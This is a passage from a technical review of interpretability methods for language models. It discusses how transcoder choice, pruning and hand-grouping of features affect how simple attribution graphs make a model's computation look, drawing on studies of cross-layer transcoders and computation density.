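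Such a test could use existing methods. One could take the local replacement model for a prompt and hold its error terms fixed, so that the unpruned graph reproduces the output exactly and any divergence is due to pruning. The features deleted by the node cut would be set to their values on a contrasting prompt in one run and to zero in another. A further run would also block the deleted edges. Equally large sets chosen at random or by PIE's score would provide a comparison. Finally, an optimiser could set each deleted feature anywhere between zero and its recorded value. If the output changed only in this last run, the deleted features would matter mainly through contributions that normally cancel, and one could restore the features that the optimiser had changed most.

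## What a small graph says about how simple the computation is

A published diagram may have only half a dozen boxes because the model needs only a few steps for the prompt, because the replacement model merged several of the model's steps into one, because pruning deleted some steps, or because the researcher drew only part of what was left. For the same computation on the prompt about Dallas, Birardi and Paulo sorted their 458 features into 8 groups, while the human annotator sorted 21 features into 5.

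The pruning method alone can greatly change a graph's size. In the graphs of Bushnaq and colleagues, the stricter method kept 150 nodes and the ordinary one kept 6. A graph may therefore be easy to read only because pruning removed the difficult parts.

### Path length in the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues use average path length as a measure of a graph's complexity, since a reader has to interpret every link between the prompt and the output. The measure covers all paths from token embeddings to the logit $L$, weighted by strength. If $A$ is the matrix of shares and $E$ the set of embeddings, the fraction of this influence that arrives within $\ell$ edges is

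$$P_\ell = \frac{\sum_{e \in E} (A + A^2 + \cdots + A^\ell)[L,e]}{\sum_{e \in E} B[L,e]}$$

In the seven-node graph, embeddings contribute 0.10 along paths with two edges and 0.54 along paths with three, for a replacement score of 0.64. Dividing the cumulative contributions by this score gives $P_2$ = 0.16 and $P_3$ = 1. The average path length is (0.10 × 2 + 0.54 × 3) / 0.64 = 2.84.

The published average path lengths of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for PLTs come from a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The real gap may be wider, because error nodes lower the measured average, and probably lower it more for PLTs, whose graphs tend to have more error. Suppose two equally strong paths lead to a logit, one with two edges and one with six, and every feature gets 10% of its input from error nodes. The long path passes through five features and loses 41% of its strength, while the short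 path passes through one and loses 10%. The measured average is then 3.6 instead of 4.

Much of the difference comes from chains of similar features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, these all collapse into features in layer 1.

If the seven features only pass on and amplify the same information, merging them loses nothing of interest and gives the reader one label to read instead of seven. Merging also makes tracing more reliable, because a single missing feature in a long chain can stop the reader from tracing further back. Pruning or a gap in the transcoder could easily leave a feature out.

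Part of the PLT graph doesn't fit this reading. Some of the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents its causal steps.

### When a merged chain hides real steps

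Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that such omissions are a predictable result of how researchers train CLTs. They built a toy model by hand, so they knew its true algorithm. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each +1 for true or −1 for false, and it determines whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Four neurons in the first layer check the pairs. One, for example, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$. A single neuron in the second layer adds their outputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both conditions hold.

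The PLTs learned both steps. The CLT also reconstructed the model perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table, and four of them each recognised one combination of inputs for which the answer is "true". A graph made from this CLT would show one step from the inputs to the answer. The model does use a second step, because breaking the connection between its two layers destroys the answer.

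Lookup tables usually need more features than a step-by-step method, so training should discourage them. Lange and colleagues explain that a CLT can still favour them because a feature can write to additional layers with almost no added penalty. Training penalises each feature according to the combined norm of everything it writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, its combined norm is 3, whereas nine separate features that each write one of those vectors have norms that add up to 9. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used also levels off as the norm grows, which further reduces the added penalty for writing to more layers.

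The evidence from language models is less direct. In CLTs that Lange and colleagues trained for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B graphs built with a CLT, nearly all the contribution to the top logit came from features in the first two layers, while in graphs built with PLTs it was spread evenly over the layers. These results fit the theory, but they also fit the harmless reading, because if a feature starts in the first layer and persists, a CLT will correctly represent it once, in the first layer.

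The pattern is also weaker in a newer CLT. *Cross-Layer TopK* trains a CLT that learns how to distribute 360 active features over the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 each, and the last layer received fewer than one. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the paper attributes this to the same long-range writing, which uses few active features. So the active features shift somewhat towards early layers, but they are far from concentrated in the first one.

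Gemma-2-2B has memorised the text of the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains late features that promote any form of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This suggests the model combines general grammar with a memorised correction. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph. The important features there connect mainly to the first two layers, as if the model simply looked up the phrase.

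The steering results are good evidence that the verb features affect what the model does. They don't show which graph is more accurate, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the PLTs may have introduced intermediate structure that isn't in the model. One of them also mentioned in a discussion of the work that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, for reasons they couldn't yet explain, so the missing verb features might be part of a wider problem with this kind of text.

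In the same discussion, a reader suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, since a wrong mechanism matters most when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues had not run this test, but a simplified lookup table illustrates how it could fail. The table has four features of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, one for each "true" combination, and matches the model on all 16 combinations of +1 and −1. But when $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original model outputs 1 and the lookup table outputs 0.

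Their preferred remedy is to penalise what a feature writes to each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers is penalised about as much as having nine features, but they had not tried it. Another reader experimented a little with this penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Each feature could instead be limited to the next five layers or so, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

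Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test that gives some idea of how far the two mechanisms diverge, making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs reconstruct the model's activations better, but they were slightly worse at reproducing the direction of the effects and clearly worse at reproducing their size.

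A short path in a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence that the model takes few steps. Building a PLT graph for the same prompt is a reasonable first check. If the PLT graph contains an intermediate step that the CLT graph lacks, one can break the connection between the relevant layers in the original model. The behaviour should persist if the layers were only repeating the same information, and fail if the later layer needed the earlier layer's result.

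### From a pruned graph to a diagram

A researcher turns a pruned graph into a diagram by tracing strong paths in the viewer, labeling the features along them and grouping selected features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues group features that share a property relevant to their claim, such as the contexts in which the features are active, the tokens they promote or the nodes they connect to.

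Such groups can be quite mixed. The "Michael Jordan" supernode in the basketball diagram combines features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Jordan and unrelated things. One feature in the group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Grouping them is defensible because they all carry information about the athlete on this prompt, but a single box hides the complexity of how the model recognizes a name.

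The diagrams simplify the picture further by leaving out features that are necessary but uninteresting, and Ameisen and colleagues did not score what remains. They suggest comparing families of related prompts and setting aside features active on all of them. That would at least replace personal judgement with a rule, and someone could then measure how much the rule removes.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives a figure for the loss in a related kind of circuit. According to the review, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features could explain most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, but the circuits they interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Because the well-tested circuit was different from the one they understood well, it would be a mistake to quote the score of one for the other.

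Interventions on supernodes can support a diagram without showing that it is complete. In the diagram for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digits while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. This fits the diagram. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem real, but this simple explanation of how they work doesn't predict the second result.

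These tests are also fairly easy to pass, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole supernode at once, and tried several ranges of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect on the logit.

### Automatic grouping

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to make this selection by explicit rules, which Birardi and Paulo later developed further. It works as follows:

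1. Keep the most influential features, up to 95% of the total influence. (Some early experiments used 60% to 80%.)
2. Have a language model list the concepts in the prompt and write four or five short "probe" prompts about them, with similar grammar but different content.
3. Measure where each feature is active in the probes.
4. Assign each feature a role. A feature that always peaks on the same word is a detector for that word. One that peaks on function words such as "is", in layer 7 or later, promotes an upcoming answer. Other features stand for broader concepts or for relationships.
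5. Merge features with the same role and name, and drop those that behave inconsistently across the probes.

The first version of *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports replacing more than 600 unlabelled features with about 30 to 50 named groups. Over five prompts, the average completeness score fell from 0.90 to 0.83 and the average replacement score from 0.70 to 0.54. On the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's 8 groups had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the 5 groups chosen by hand.

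These scores depend on which features the selection keeps, not on how many groups they form. The 8 groups score well because they contain 458 features. Putting all 458 in one group would give the same scores and a simpler diagram, so the number of groups doesn't measure how simple the computation is.

The paper also compares its groups with clusters based on the geometry of the features' activations. Members of its groups peaked on the same kind of token more consistently (0.425 compared with 0.183) and had more similar activation patterns (0.762 compared with 0.130). This is expected, because the rules sort features by where they peak.

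Swapping entities is a better test of the labels. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the new answer. Across 2,450 swaps between US states, changing the groups for the state and its capital worked in 43.6% of cases. Changing the same number of random features in the same layers almost never worked. The labels are therefore informative, though success rates varied a lot between subjects and were very low for paintings.

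Changing more groups often made the result worse. When the researchers also swapped the groups for the city, the success rate for states fell to 31.5%. For questions about book authors, also swapping the groups for a character lowered the rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. So a successful swap shows that the chosen features can redirect the answer, but it can't show that they account for most of the computation.

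In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. A drop in the right answer's logit when a supernode is suppressed is therefore weak evidence for the supernode's label, unless suppressing a random set of features of the same size has less effect. Checking which other supernodes weaken, as Ameisen and colleagues also do, is more informative because it tests a specific connection in the diagram.

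### How much of the model a prediction needs

Leaving out the transcoder and the hand selection helps show how simple the model's own computation is. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) did this for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In their graphs, a node is the model's internal state at one token position. An edge is what a single attention head moves from one position to another, the output of an MLP, or the part of the state that passes through unchanged. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges on a 100-token text.

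Each edge's score is the size of the vector it carries, as a share of everything that enters the target node. The search starts at the last token and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge connected to the subgraph, until the subgraph reaches a set size. The researchers then switch off all other edges and measure the total variation distance between the new output and the original. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in token probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the full model and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the subgraph, the distance is 0.2.

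Kervadec and colleagues ran the search at 26 sizes on thousands of short passages from Wikipedia and found two phases. In the "construction phase", between 0.01% and 1% of the edges, each addition improves the output considerably. About 0.1% is enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovers 40% to 60% of the probability. In the "refinement phase", above 1%, the output improves slowly, and getting much above 60% of the probability takes about ten times as many edges.

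On a 100-token text, 0.1% of the edges is still about 5,000, and 1% is about 50,000. The computation behind a prediction can therefore use a small fraction of the whole model and still be far too complicated for a diagram. How simple it looks also depends on what one wants to explain. An attribution graph usually covers only the few most likely tokens, so it can be small even if the computation behind the probabilities of the other tokens is much larger.

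About 80% of the edges needed for the top token come from early layers, while the refinement phase adds mainly later layers and attention. The small subgraphs for two random passages share about half of the components involved, measured by the Jaccard index. These shared components may do the same kind of routine but necessary work that hand-made diagrams leave out, although Kervadec and colleagues did not test what they do.

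Some inputs need more of the model than others. Subgraphs were larger when the model was less certain of the next token and when it predicted rarer words. Both effects are modest. The correlation with uncertainty averaged 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation, and the correlation with word frequency ranged from −0.22 to −0.45. Subgraph sizes correlated more strongly between models, at 0.52 on average, which suggests that the differences lie partly in the texts.

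These are upper limits on the size of the smallest adequate subgraph, because a better search might find smaller ones. The score measures the size of a contribution, not its causal effect. Switching edges off can also put a model into an unnatural state, although a gentler way of switching off attention gave similar results. The count treats a whole MLP at one position as a single edge, even though it contains thousands of neurons. Computation density therefore measures how many routes information takes, but gives little information about how complicated the processing is along the way.

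Kervadec and colleagues suggest that a subgraph needs at least 0.1% of the edges to reach a basic level of faithfulness. Default pruning of attribution graphs keeps about 0.2%, but the two kinds of edge are so different that the similarity means little.

### Comparing node counts

At a fixed threshold, a difference in node count is most informative if the two graphs come from the same model and transcoder, with the same settings and prompts of about the same length. Even then, the error nodes are worth checking, because one error node can replace several features. Suppose ten features each have 10% of the influence on one prompt. On another prompt, the computation is equally complex, but the transcoder fails to represent eight of the ten equivalent features, and their combined 80% of the influence ends up in a single error node. A node threshold of 0.8 keeps eight nodes in the first graph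 and one in the second.

Node counts from different transcoders are not comparable, even for the same model. With the four CLTs that *Cross-Layer TopK* compares, a 20-token prompt would have from about 5,800 to 9,000 active features. Pruning doesn't remove these differences, because it keeps a share of whatever influence the transcoder produces. Roles split among several features and chains of repeated features can widen the differences further.

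The choice of unit matters at least as much. In the study of subject-verb agreement, about 100 features explained most of the behaviour, but explaining half of it with neurons took roughly 1,500. Within a single model, *DifFRACT* reports 82 to 605 active features per token in the image transcoders and 23 to 394 in the text transcoders, so node counts for the two streams have different starting points.

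Comparing models combines all of these problems, since each model needs its own transcoder and may have a different number of layers. If one model's graph has 200 nodes and another's has 400, this alone is no reason to think the second model solves the task in a more complicated way.

Path lengths also depend on pruning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses the average shortest path in the pruned graph as one of its signals for detecting faulty reasoning. This differs from the weighted average of Ameisen and colleagues. In the seven-node graph, pruning F2 lengthens the shortest path from E2 to the logit from two edges to three. The average shortest path can still help predict errors if the settings stay the same, because a predictor doesn't have to measure complexity to be useful.

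To compare complexity, it makes more sense to fix the quality of the explanation than the pruning threshold. With a single transcoder, one could find the smallest graph for each prompt that reaches a replacement score of, say, 0.5, counting deleted nodes and edges as error. For different transcoders or models, quality has to be measured against the original model's output, as in Kervadec and colleagues' curves. One would then compare how many features each graph needs to reproduce its model's output to within the same total variation distance, with everything left out replaced in the same way. The result would still depend on the transcoders, but a computation could no longer look simple just because its graph explained less.
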